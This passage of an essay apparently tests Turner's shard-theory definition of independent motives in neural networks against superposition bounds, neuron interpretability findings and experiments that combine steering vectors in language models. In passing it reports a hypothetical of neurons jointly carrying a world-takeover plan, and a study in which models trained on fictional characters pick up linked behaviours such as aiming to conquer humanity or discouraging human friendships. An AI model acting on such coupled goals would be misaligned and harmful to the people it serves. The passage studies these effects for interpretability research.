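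In this code, turning on the stairs circuit always adds u₃, so the activation vector is still an exact sum of one part per circuit. However, a linear readout can't recover those parts exactly. Garg and colleagues distinguish these two properties as linear representation and linear accessibility, and a superposed code can have the first without having the second exactly. Whether such a code is compositional under Turner's definition depends on whether the definition requires a network only to write its shards separately or also to read them separately.

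Joint activation is important in shard theory. In Turner's example, a person's wish for food and wish to see their parents shape one plan, and superposed motives interfere in situations like this. The toy networks tended to give perpendicular directions to features that often occurred together and overlapping directions to features that rarely did. If motives are represented the same way, those that often shape a plan together should be fairly easy to separate. But when the toy networks had too few dimensions, they merged features that occurred together into a single direction, and two motives merged this way would count as one shard.

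### Coloured shapes

Chris Olah, who also co-wrote the toy-model work, later argued in *Distributed Representations* (2023) that composition and superposition compete for the same space. He borrows an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which on-or-off neurons represent coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes give 16 objects.

| Code | Neurons | A green square | What the code allows |
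|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | Its own neuron | Any set of objects at once |
| Compositional | 8 | The "green" neuron and the "square" neuron | Separate readout of colour and shape |
| Dense | 4 | An arbitrary pattern, such as on, off, on, on | One object at a time |

The dense code uses the fewest neurons because four neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns, one for each object. But a linear decoder generally can't pick out the green objects from it, and switching on two objects' patterns together can produce a third object's pattern. The compositional code needs twice as many neurons, but a later layer can respond to green whatever the shape.

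Olah's argument is based on counting the patterns a group of neurons can form, which is 2^m for m neurons. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so n can't exceed m. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the same neurons can represent 2^m items, although retrieving them takes a nonlinear operation. Ten neurons can therefore represent ten features that combine freely, or 1,024 items that never occur together. If at most two features are active at once, ten neurons have enough patterns for 44 features, which have 991 possible states. Thorpe described a mixed code of this sort, in which colours share neurons with other colours, and shapes with other shapes. For example, two neurons firing together might represent green, and two others square.

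For example, the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a language model's input don't combine, because each position in the text holds only one. The model can therefore represent many more tokens than it has dimensions. According to Guha, vocabularies typically contain 30,000 to 130,000 tokens, and each token has its own vector in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions.

Independent activation requires that shards combine freely, which takes the most dimensions per shard. A network can hold more shards than it has dimensions if it doesn't have to represent every combination of them. The conflict Turner noticed is therefore real, even though the step about right angles was mistaken.

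However, Olah's count is for neurons that are only on or off. A real activation can take many values, and a single 16-bit number has enough patterns for 16 on/off shards if the a + 2b trick is extended to further powers of two. Elhage and colleagues describe a similar way to pack two graded quantities into one number: round the first down and use the remaining digits for the second. With one digit for the first, 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.352, from which a network could recover 0.52 exactly but 0.37 only as 0.3. They doubt that networks make much use of such codes. If that is right, the number of dimensions is a better guide to a layer's capacity than the number of patterns.

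### What the cap threatens

Turner's definition requires only two shards, and any layer with at least two dimensions has room for those. A language model with 100,000 motivational circuits would still qualify if two of them met the conditions. So the cap is no reason to deny that a policy has shards. It is a problem for the more ambitious project of listing all of a policy's shards and showing that each can combine freely with the rest.

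Even then, alternatives within a group don't each need a dimension. The bound that Uselis and colleagues prove depends on the number of concepts, not on how many values each can take. Their example fits three concepts with 12 values each into three dimensions. A policy could likewise fit 36 motives into three dimensions if they came in three groups of 12, with exactly one motive from each group active at a time. The hungry and thirsty mice, which pursued either food or water, may have had a small group like this.

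The cap also applies only to a single activation vector, not to a whole network. A transformer holds a separate vector for every token at every layer, so a text of 1,000 tokens gives each layer 1,000 vectors. A shard that matters at one token doesn't need a direction at every other token. Different layers provide limited extra room, because each layer adds its output to a running total, and what an early layer added tends to stay there. Still, the cap doesn't limit the whole model to d_model shards. In the maze-solving network, the layer with the cheese vector has 32,768 entries, far more than the number of motives anyone has proposed for the mouse.

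A language model very probably has more than d_model features, but it is less obvious that it has more than d_model shards. Guha cites work that extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model whose d_model is far smaller than that. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. They chose the length of the list, so the millions aren't a direct count of the model's features.

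Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there may nevertheless be a true number of features. They assume that each activation vector is an exact sum of at most K features from some list, and that these features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Any shorter list that describes every vector exactly must then use at least 2K features for some vectors. They also trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the features in lists of roughly 4,000 reappeared in every longer list they tried, up to 131,072 features. We would expect much less agreement if the autoencoders had divided the space arbitrarily.

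But most features don't look like motives. They stand for things like surnames, legal terms or the Golden Gate Bridge. Yet when researchers strongly amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated contexts. If a circuit is motivational whenever forcing it on pushes the agent towards the same outcome from many starting points, this feature seems to qualify. A model could then have nearly as many shards as features, and Turner would be right that the cap is far too low. If a motive has to be something the model pursues through its plans, a few thousand might be more than enough, and it would be hard to list that many for a person. So whether Turner's objection about numbers holds depends on what "motivational" means.

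Superposition can still cause trouble for a policy with only two shards, because they share the layer with every other feature it stores. Suppose the robot's third direction stands for daylight, which isn't a motive, while the other two still stand for the dock and crumbs. In daylight, the robot's reading of either motive drops by 0.5, and if both motives are active, both readings fall to zero. To read a shard exactly, a later layer needs a vector that is perpendicular to the directions of all other features, including those that aren't motives. If those directions already span the space, no such vector exists.

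A network can avoid this by reserving a dimension for each of the two shards, as the toy networks often did for their most important features. Training might also reserve a dimension for a strong motive. Without these dimensions, the network would have no shards under a definition that requires exact linear readout, however weak the interference.

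## Allowing shards to overlap slightly

In reply to Turner's post, the commenter samshap suggested requiring the shards' directions to have the restricted isometry property instead of being perpendicular. This condition comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. In practice, samshap explained, the dot product of any two shards' directions would have to be at most some small number ε, rather than exactly 0. If few shards are active at once, the number of shards could then grow polynomially with the width of the network, and later layers could still recover every shard's strength.

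### Two measures of overlap

Suppose a layer has n shards with directions v₁ to vₙ, all of length 1. If V is the matrix with these directions as its columns and a is the list of the shards' strengths, the layer holds h = V·a. The directions have the restricted isometry property of order k, with constant δ, if every list with at most k nonzero strengths satisfies

(1 − δ)·‖a‖² ≤ ‖V·a‖² ≤ (1 + δ)·‖a‖²

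Here ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared strengths, and ‖V·a‖² is the squared length of the activation vector. When δ is small, a few active shards can't come close to cancelling each other out. Two different lists of strengths, each with k active shards, can differ in up to 2k places, so if δ is below 1 at order 2k, no two such lists produce the same activation vector.

Coherence, written μ, is a simpler measure, defined as the size of the largest dot product between any two of the directions. Strictly speaking, samshap's inequality limits μ rather than δ, but for pairs of shards this makes no difference, since δ equals μ when k is 2. For larger k, coherence guarantees only that δ is at most (k − 1)·μ, the value it takes if all the overlaps combine in the worst way. This happens in the cleaning robot whose dock, crumb and stairs directions are 120 degrees apart. Its coherence is 0.5, but δ is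 1 with all three circuits active, because the directions cancel completely.

### Five active shards, or thirty-three

Coherence limits how many shards can safely be active. Suppose two different lists, each with at most k active shards, produce the same activation vector. Subtracting one list from the other leaves at most 2k nonzero numbers, whose directions must cancel out. Let the largest of these numbers have size c and belong to v₁. The other 2k − 1 have to cancel it, but each contributes at most μ·c along v₁, so (2k − 1)·μ must be at least 1. Such a mix-up is therefore impossible when

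k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

A standard theorem of compressed sensing shows that practical methods will find the right list below this limit. One method is to choose the list whose strengths have the smallest total size among all the lists that would produce h.

The Welch bound says how small μ can be. However one arranges n directions in d dimensions, the squares of all their dot products, including each direction's with itself, add up to at least n²/d. It follows that

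μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d·(n − 1)))

For a layer of width 4,096 with 100,000 shards, the largest overlap, μ, is at least 0.015, so the guarantee covers at most 33 active shards. If the directions are random, the usual estimate of μ is √(4·ln n / d), or 0.106, and the guarantee covers only 5.

Adding shards hardly changes the figure of 33. As n grows, the Welch bound approaches 1/√d, which is 1/64 here and allows 32 active shards. A known construction fits 8,392,704 directions into 4,096 dimensions with no overlap above 1/64. A layer designed this way could store eight million shards and guarantee recovery of any 32 that are active together, though there is no reason to expect training to find such an arrangement.

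That arrangement has about d²/2 directions, so "polynomial" is correct if the permitted overlap shrinks like 1/√d. If the overlap stays fixed while the width grows, the number of directions grows exponentially. *The Physics of Representations* gives it as roughly exp(dε²), where ε is the overlap, leaving out constants. The estimate for random directions divides the exponent by 4, so an overlap of 0.1 allows about 28,000 directions at width 4,096 and 780 million at width 8,192. But the number of active shards that the guarantee covers depends on the overlap, and it stays at 5 for an overlap of 0.1 even as the width grows.

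These guarantees hold for every combination of shards and strengths. Random directions usually do much better, because they have the restricted isometry property for far larger k than their coherence implies. By a standard estimate, a solver will typically recover the strengths if 2k·ln(n/k) + 1.25k is less than d. For 100,000 random directions at width 4,096, that allows about 320 active shards instead of 5.

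### Reading the shards in one pass

The figure of 320 is for a separate solver that works on each activation vector until it finds the answer. A neuron in a later layer only takes the dot product of the activation vector with one fixed vector, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, so the other active shards add noise to its reading. When k shards are active at strength 1 and the directions are random, the variance of this noise is about k/d. The table gives the expected results for 100,000 shards at width 4,096 if a shard counts as on when its reading is above 0.5.

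| Active shards | Typical noise in a reading | Inactive shards that read as on | Active shards that read as off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.09 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 100 | 0.16 | About 70 | Almost none |
| 320 | 0.28 | About 3,700 | About 12 |

A solver would typically recover all 320 strengths, but a single pass produces more than ten false alarms for every active shard. A single pass can handle a few dozen active shards.

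If every active shard has strength 1, a threshold on a single pass can tell which shards are on whenever the solver's guarantee holds. In the worst case, an active shard reads 1 − (k − 1)·μ and an inactive one reads k·μ. The first is larger exactly when k is below (1 + 1/μ)/2, which is also the condition for the solver's guarantee. But a single pass can miss a weak shard. With the lowest possible coherence, 0.015, a shard at a tenth of full strength is certain to read higher than the inactive ones only if at most three others are active at full strength.

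A solver finds the correct strengths by repeatedly correcting its estimates. In each pass, it computes the activation vector its current estimates would produce, subtracts this from the real one, reads each circuit's strength from the remainder, and adds these readings to its estimates. In the robot with three motives, when the dock and crumb circuits are both on, the first pass reads each at 0.5. Further passes raise both estimates to 0.75, then 0.875, and closer and closer to 1, while the ReLU keeps stairs at 0.

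Each pass resembles one layer of a neural network, so a deep network could in principle carry out several. In comments on sparse autoencoders, samshap made a related point, arguing that their single-layer encoder is too weak to solve the recovery problem and that a language model doesn't have to extract everything from an activation vector in one step. However, repeating the calculation for 100,000 shards requires an estimate for each shard, and the neurons of one layer usually couldn't hold that many. *The Physics of Representations* describes this as too resource-intensive to be practical and predicts that networks tolerate the interference instead. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also thinks that error correction is probably not worthwhile.

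### Are few motives active at once?

Shard theory gives some reason to expect so, since a shard is by definition active in some situations and not in others. But a person driving to meet their parents for dinner may be hungry and keen to see them, and also slightly tired, slightly worried about being late, wary of the lorry ahead and reluctant to waste petrol. Perhaps most motives are weakly active most of the time.

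The noise in a reading is about √(Σ aⱼ² / d), where the sum is over the strengths aⱼ of all the other active shards. Suppose ten motives are active at strength 1 and a thousand at strength 0.1. The thousand weak motives contribute as much to the sum as the ten strong ones, and the noise is about 0.07. Later layers can still read the strong motives easily, but they can't identify which weak ones are active. Weak motives could influence behaviour as a group if those favouring the same action had partly aligned directions, but they would then overlap more than random directions do, making them harder to separate.

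Nobody seems to have counted the motives active in a network at one time, though several researchers have measured how sparse its other activity is. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons in the MLP layers of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. MLP layers alternate with attention layers in a transformer and do much of its computation on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of these neurons' activations to zero at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activity can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

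Both results suggest that weak activity does little for ordinary text prediction. They are weaker evidence about motives, since a weak reluctance that matters in one conversation in a thousand would hardly show up in an average. Sparse activity can also still involve many features. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) trained an autoencoder on a language model. The autoencoder uses 1,024 of its 50,000 features at a time, about three times as many as a solver could recover from random directions in the wider layer of the example above. Claflin set that number in advance, so it doesn't measure how many features the model was using, and few of them are likely to be motives.

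### How much interference is too much?

Under samshap's condition, any two shards can be on or off in all four combinations, but this doesn't mean that all the shards can combine freely. With 33 already on, a 34th might be unreadable, so the number of active shards affects whether another can activate effectively. Like Turner's original cap, this limit is a problem only for a complete list of shards, not for the two that the definition requires.

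The condition also leaves open how small ε has to be. Overlap causes problems only when later layers read the code. If a later layer ignores any dock reading below a threshold, and interference never reaches that threshold, the crumb circuit doesn't affect whether the robot is drawn to the dock. According to *The Physics of Representations*, a reliable readout needs a threshold higher than the greatest interference and lower than the weakest real signal. This is a better test of independence than a fixed value of ε, because an overlap of 0.1 may be harmless in one network and disruptive in another.

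Allowing slight overlap still doesn't produce a sharp boundary. The robot with three motives in a plane misreads them only when all three are active, which happens once in 8,000 steps under the earlier assumptions, and most people would surely say it has three shards. If it misread them on every second step, they might not. How often the robot misreads its motives depends on the flats as well as the network, and someone could design a flat to cause misreadings. For example, if ten objects activate ten features that each overlap with the crumb direction by 0.05, the robot will read crumbs at 0.5 where there are none.

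Anyone using a graded definition would therefore have to report how often one circuit's activity changes whether another counts as on, and over which situations. Kwa doubted that motivations need a compositional code at all, and might see this as another reason to study networks before settling on a definition.

### Are real neurons in superposition?

How much this matters in practice depends on how much real networks rely on overlapping directions. Much of the original evidence came from single neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, such as one in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers explained such neurons by superposition, which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated in toy models.

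Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this was a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to introduce the superposition account. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features but no extra size or data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent.

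Cammarata's explanation is that a neuron also starts to detect related features as it learns. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The cat-and-car neuron turned out to respond to V shapes in general.

When Cammarata trained the improved image model at different sizes, neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as cars in general, which larger versions divided into particular kinds of car. The smaller versions didn't pack unrelated concepts together. If motives work in the same way, a network with too few dimensions for separate ice cream and cookie shards would have one shard for sweet food instead of two that overlap. The number of dimensions would then limit how finely the network divides its motives, without necessarily causing interference between them.

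There is dispute over how far the 90 per cent estimate supports this. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose. Cammarata accepts, in notes on the estimate, that it depends on what one counts as one thing and how much weak activity one includes. Thezvi observes in *I Can See Everything* that it also isn't directly comparable with the 1.7 per cent that Cammarata's earlier project interpreted in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. In a random sample of 500 of that model's neurons, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026).

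Nanda's other worry is closer to shard theory. A neuron for pointed objects might help carry out a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. If motives consist of combinations like this, researchers could label every neuron accurately and still miss the motives.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" to the output for both. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This supports samshap's repair, because sharing a neuron does little harm if its different uses rarely coincide.

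In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap describe each neuron as a steering vector switched on by context. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, multiplied by a strength that depends on the input, just as the crumb circuit adds b·v. They found that neurons' output vectors steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained steering vectors do. So the form that Turner's definition requires is very common in language models. Most neurons presumably have nothing to do with motivation, though, and Part 1 found that facts usually depend on many neurons at once, as motives may well do too.

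### Where the neurons write

Turner's cap concerns the residual stream, the running total of width d_model that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Overlap is needed there even if every neuron has exactly one meaning, a distinction that *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes in its title. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons but a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors can't all be perpendicular. If they all point in different directions, the largest overlap is at least 0.025 by the Welch bound. With that much overlap, recovery is guaranteed for at most 20 active neurons.

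Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Neurons throughout the model therefore encode information in the residual stream in much the same way, and they compete for the same directions rather than each layer having its own.

Linsefors therefore expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and overlap everywhere would cause too much noise. An earlier note from the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, also described features as overlapping more densely in the residual stream, but predicted overlap in the MLP's output as well.

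Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) measured the resulting interference in a one-layer transformer of width 256. The researchers calculated how strongly each token and each of 4,096 learned features pushes the model towards or away from every possible next token, along with the connections inside the model. This turned 2.9 million weights into about 331 million connections. One of the strongest connections from the token "IN" makes "utions" more likely to come next, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect.

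Most interference had little effect. Removing the 70 per cent of connections with the smallest effect on the output raised the model's prediction error by 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.1. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, and had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. This supports the view that typical interference is much milder than the worst case. But a connection's size was a poor guide to its usefulness. Someone who looked for shards by tracing large weights from "dock in view" to the robot's moves could easily find influences that never matter in practice.

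### When the code isn't a sum

All the mathematics of overlap assumes that a network adds up one vector per shard. Claflin tested this assumption on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, using a sparse autoencoder to write the layer's activations as sums of features. Claflin then used a second model to predict the autoencoder's error from the individual features and their interactions. This removed 23.4 per cent of the error, but the interactions accounted for only 4.5 per cent of that improvement. Changing one interaction feature had a non-additive effect on formal and emotional words (p = 0.027), but Claflin had chosen that feature from 7,500 for its high sensitivity, so this is weak evidence against the assumption. A plain sum seems to be a good approximation in this layer.

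Some features don't have separate directions. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* (2026) describes how language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the largest overlap is 0.90, between days three apart, and the coherence guarantee covers only one day at a time. That is enough for a calendar, but it wouldn't be enough for motives that shape a plan together.

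Hewitt (2026) presents a more serious difficulty in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Hewitt trained two steering vectors that each made a language model perform a different task. When Hewitt added both at once, the model performed an unrelated third task. In another experiment, a single vector produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. Limiting the overlap between directions can't prevent this, because it doesn't constrain how later layers respond to their sum.

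Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so they may be unlike anything the network produces by itself. Hewitt replies that there is no good reason to regard vectors obtained by other methods as more natural. The output vectors of neurons may be an exception, since the network adds them to the residual stream. Adding pairs of neuron output vectors, at strengths that occur in ordinary use, would be a fairer test of whether two motives keep their separate effects when both are active.

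## Whether motivations combine independently in language models

Turner introduced the May 2024 definition by claiming a surprisingly deep link between AI systems that people can control with steering vectors and policies made of shards. If each motive has its own direction, adding that direction to a model's activations should strengthen that motive without changing the others. The intervention would then have the same effect as the model's own circuits when a situation activates a shard.

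### Where steering vectors came from

In a later argument about AI risk, Turner said that steering vectors came from shard theory, specifically from thinking about how to activate particular shards more or less strongly by adding a direction. The other person had expected the method to fail, and Turner took its success as evidence against the idea that an intelligent system's abilities all serve one goal, which nobody can remove while keeping the abilities. MATS also lists steering vectors among the empirical insights that shard theory helped produce.

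After the experiments on the maze-solving mouse, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2 XL in 2023. They ran the model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a multiple of the resulting vector to the model's activations while it continued the phrase "I hate you because". The continuation became affectionate. Another vector made the model repeatedly mention weddings. Making such a vector takes two short runs of the model and no training, and steering models this way soon became a small research field.

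Turner deserves credit for the forecast, but Subramani and colleagues had already extracted what they called steering vectors from a smaller GPT-2 model in 2022, without shard theory or any other theory of motivation. Turner's definition also requires two motives that can be on or off in any combination, while a vector that makes a model affectionate changes one thing at a time.

### A test with four conditions

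Suppose that a language model works as a shopping assistant. One vector makes it look for the lowest price, and another makes it avoid shops that collect personal data. An experimenter gives it the same requests with neither vector, with each vector alone and with both, and records how often it picks the cheapest offer and how often it avoids data-collecting shops. For either measure, let s₁₀ be the result with only the thrift vector, s₀₁ the result with only the privacy vector, and so on. The interaction is

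I = s₁₁ − s₁₀ − s₀₁ + s₀₀

The quantity I measures how much the privacy vector changes the thrift vector's effect. If the thrift vector raises the share of cheapest offers from 20 to 60 per cent by itself, but from 20 to 55 per cent with the privacy vector on, I is −5 points.

The assistant would look like a policy with shards if each vector changed its own measure by about the same amount whether or not the other vector was on, and barely changed the other vector's measure. The evidence would count against shards if one vector cancelled the other, if the thrift vector also made the assistant protective of privacy, or if the two together produced some third behaviour. Gibberish would be weak evidence either way, because adding any large enough vector can cause it, so the experimenter should also try random vectors of the same length.

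A large interaction in behaviour doesn't always mean that the circuits interfere. If the cheapest shop always collects data, the assistant has to give up one aim, even if both circuits stay fully active. Some requests should therefore let it satisfy both aims, and the experimenter should check the activations in later layers.

Whether two effects appear to combine independently also depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose that two vectors each raise the rate of the same behaviour from 5 to 30 per cent. Both together should give 55 per cent if their effects add in percentage points, but 78 per cent if they add in log-odds, which is closer to how a language model computes its output probabilities. A result of 78 per cent is therefore an interaction of 23 points on the first scale and zero on the second.

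### A pair that adds up almost perfectly

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran the four conditions with persona vectors for inventiveness and nervousness. A persona vector is the average difference in activations between responses that show a trait and responses that don't. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the steered responses from 0 to 100.

| Vectors added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
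|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

The interaction is −0.3 points for inventiveness and −0.6 for nervousness, compared with effects of 25 and 33 points for the vectors themselves. The side effects on carelessness add up exactly. This is a very good result, but Feng and colleagues chose these two vectors because they were nearly perpendicular. Many of their other vectors weren't. The vectors for calm and dependable, for example, had a cosine similarity of 0.75.

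They also kept a vector for being outgoing at a fixed strength while varying one for compassion. The compassion vector raised the compassion score by 5.2 points with the outgoing vector on and, in their single-vector results, by 5.1 with it off. However, the model scored about 91 for compassion before any steering, which left little room for an interaction to appear.

### All the pairs

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B, which avoided selecting favourable pairs. They added the vectors for both traits at the same layer, at the highest strength in their study. A pair kept both traits if each still scored at least 50 out of 100 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when its vector was added alone. By this standard, 64 pairs kept both traits, 67 kept only one, and 40 weakened both by more than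 20 points.

Three of the 19 traits were already strong without steering, so a vector could not switch them on. The remaining 120 pairs matter most for Turner's definition because both traits had room to grow. Of these, 35 kept both traits, 45 kept one and 40 weakened both, so fewer than a third combined well.

Some of the failures are weak evidence about the network, because the list includes traits such as optimistic and somber, which are hard to express in the same answer however a model represents them. Adding two perpendicular vectors of equal length also moves the activations about 1.4 times as far as adding one. Zeng and colleagues didn't compare the results with random vectors, so general damage may explain part of the loss. Lower strengths might well have produced more successes.

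How the vectors are made also matters. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, worked mainly with Llama-3-8B and the Big Five, the five dimensions psychologists most often use to describe personality. When they combined separately trained vectors, the text became incoherent before the traits had moved much. Their explanation is that each vector is trained on unsteered activations, so the second no longer fits once the first has shifted them. They therefore trained each new vector partly on activations that the earlier ones had shifted. With these vectors, they could simultaneously make the model more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable.

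This shows that the model can express the combination, but the later vectors were built to work alongside the earlier ones, and independent shards shouldn't need that. Using different layers may also help. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) cites earlier work in which applying several vectors at one layer could be destructive, and work by Stolfo and colleagues in which using separate layers worked better.

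The problem persists when traits are combined entirely in the weights. *Personality Vector* (2025) adds up the weight changes from training a model for each trait. With one trait, the correlation between the intended and the measured strength was about 0.9. With five traits merged by simple addition, it fell to 0.58.

### Do perpendicular vectors solve it?

If overlap causes the interference, researchers could make the vectors perpendicular. There is plenty of room to do this for a few attributes, but the method in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) encourages right angles without requiring them, because related attributes sometimes work better with some overlap. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) used orthogonality to separate agreeableness from openness, and the results became significantly worse.

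Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, studied the Big Five traits in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-8B, varying how strictly they made the traits' directions perpendicular. They found substantial dependence between the directions and concluded that it limits fully independent control. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that perpendicular vectors reduce interference but don't eliminate it. Its main example is warmth and sycophancy. Hardly any of the training examples used to define those vectors were warm without being sycophantic, so the interference in that case may come from the examples, and the model might still keep the two traits separate.

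The sign of an overlap also matters, which a limit on its size ignores. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that two trait vectors combine successfully if the dot product α of their directions isn't negative and the second vector is strong enough. If α is negative and the first vector has strength 1, at least one trait fails whatever the strength λ of the second. A simple linear model shows why. The readings of the two traits are

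first trait: 1 + λα

second trait: α + λ

If α is −0.3, any positive λ lowers the first reading below 1. But the first vector's strength is fixed in the theorem. In the linear model, giving both vectors a strength of 1/(1 + α), or 1.43, restores both readings to 1. Two mildly opposed traits can then be active together, provided that the increased strength doesn't disrupt the network.

### Is the direction for both the sum of the two?

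Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, started from the combination. They had three models play fictional characters, and scored the characters on eight traits taken from Jung's psychology. To get a direction for two traits together, they compared the ten characters with the highest combined score with the ten with the lowest. They then looked for the weights that best rebuilt this direction from the two single-trait directions:

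u₁₂ ≈ w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂

The joint direction has length 1, so a perfect sum would leave a remainder of 0 and random noise would leave about 1. Over twelve pairs, the average remainder was 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B. When the single-trait directions were unrelated to the pair, the average remainder was 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38, respectively.

A remainder of 0.38 is about 14 per cent of the squared length, so the sum captures most of the joint direction in these models. Some of the remainder may come from the small number of characters, since ten characters who score high on two traits will happen to share other qualities. Zai and colleagues didn't test whether steering with the fitted sum has the same effect as steering with the joint direction.

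Ordinary instructions don't combine entirely independently either. *PRISM* (2026) instructs AI systems that grade texts to give more or less weight to each of two properties, in all four combinations. Across 15 pairs of properties, the typical interaction was 0.30 times the typical main effect with mild wording and 0.34 with standard wording. For a single pair, a ratio of 0.30 would mean that changing one instruction has nearly twice as much effect under one setting of the other instruction as under the opposite setting (1.3 against 0.7). By the same measure, the ratios for Feng's inventive and nervous vectors are below 0.01.

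All of these tests need reliable vectors, and it's hard to tell in advance which vectors will work. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between how well a vector steers and how far apart the model's activations are for positive and negative examples. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that Big Five vectors depended strongly on context, and that explicit descriptions of a personality in the prompt consistently overrode them. So when a second vector has no effect, the model may lack the motive, the first vector may have suppressed it, or the second vector may be a bad one.

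### Owls and acacias

Inventiveness and nervousness are closer to styles than to motives. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that look more like motives. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about a fictional character who loves owls and acacia trees. They trained other versions on documents about a character who is interested in quantum mechanics and aims to conquer humanity, or one who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships.

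The documents alone had almost no visible effect. But when Hahm and colleagues trained the first model to say that owls were its favourite animal, it also began to prefer acacias. Across the three characters and two models, the second behaviour appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers. Training Qwen on a similar behaviour, such as a preference for cats, produced the second behaviour in at most 10 per cent. Without the documents, models didn't show it at all.

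Steering had a similar effect. Adding the vector for owls to the model given text about the character made it favour acacias in up to 60 per cent of answers. The maximums for the other two characters were 90 and 70 per cent. To check whether overlapping directions were responsible, the researchers removed the part of each vector that pointed towards the second behaviour. The second behaviour still appeared in up to 70, 80 and 60 per cent of answers.

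These are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, and the effect appeared only within limited ranges of both. The evaluation also used ten questions per behaviour. The control is still important for Turner's definition, because two directions can be perpendicular at one layer while later layers connect them, so that switching on one motive switches on the other. A test for a compositional code at that earlier layer would miss this connection.

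The connections can also form chains. In another experiment, one set of documents paired the rubber-duck style with discouraging friendships, and another set paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. Training the model only on the rubber-duck style then made it recommend whisky in 64 per cent of answers, although no document mentioned both the style and whisky.

Owls and acacias have no necessary connection. After the researchers trained the model to unlearn the second behaviour, they could still bring out the first, and the second no longer appeared. Whether two motives are independent therefore depends on the model's particular weights, and training on a few thousand examples can change it.

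Hahm and colleagues based the experiment on the hypothesis that strengthening one behaviour selects a whole persona, including its other behaviours. If language models generally work this way, persona selection is a rival to shard theory as well as a source of interference. A model could switch between many characters depending on context, each with its own motivations, but be unable to combine motivations from different characters. Its motivations would depend on context, as shard theory predicts, but would activate in sets rather than independently.

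### One utility function for a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, describe language models in a way that seems to leave no room for shards. They repeatedly asked models which of two described outcomes they preferred, and fitted a single utility function to the answers. The function gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicts that the model will choose x over y with probability

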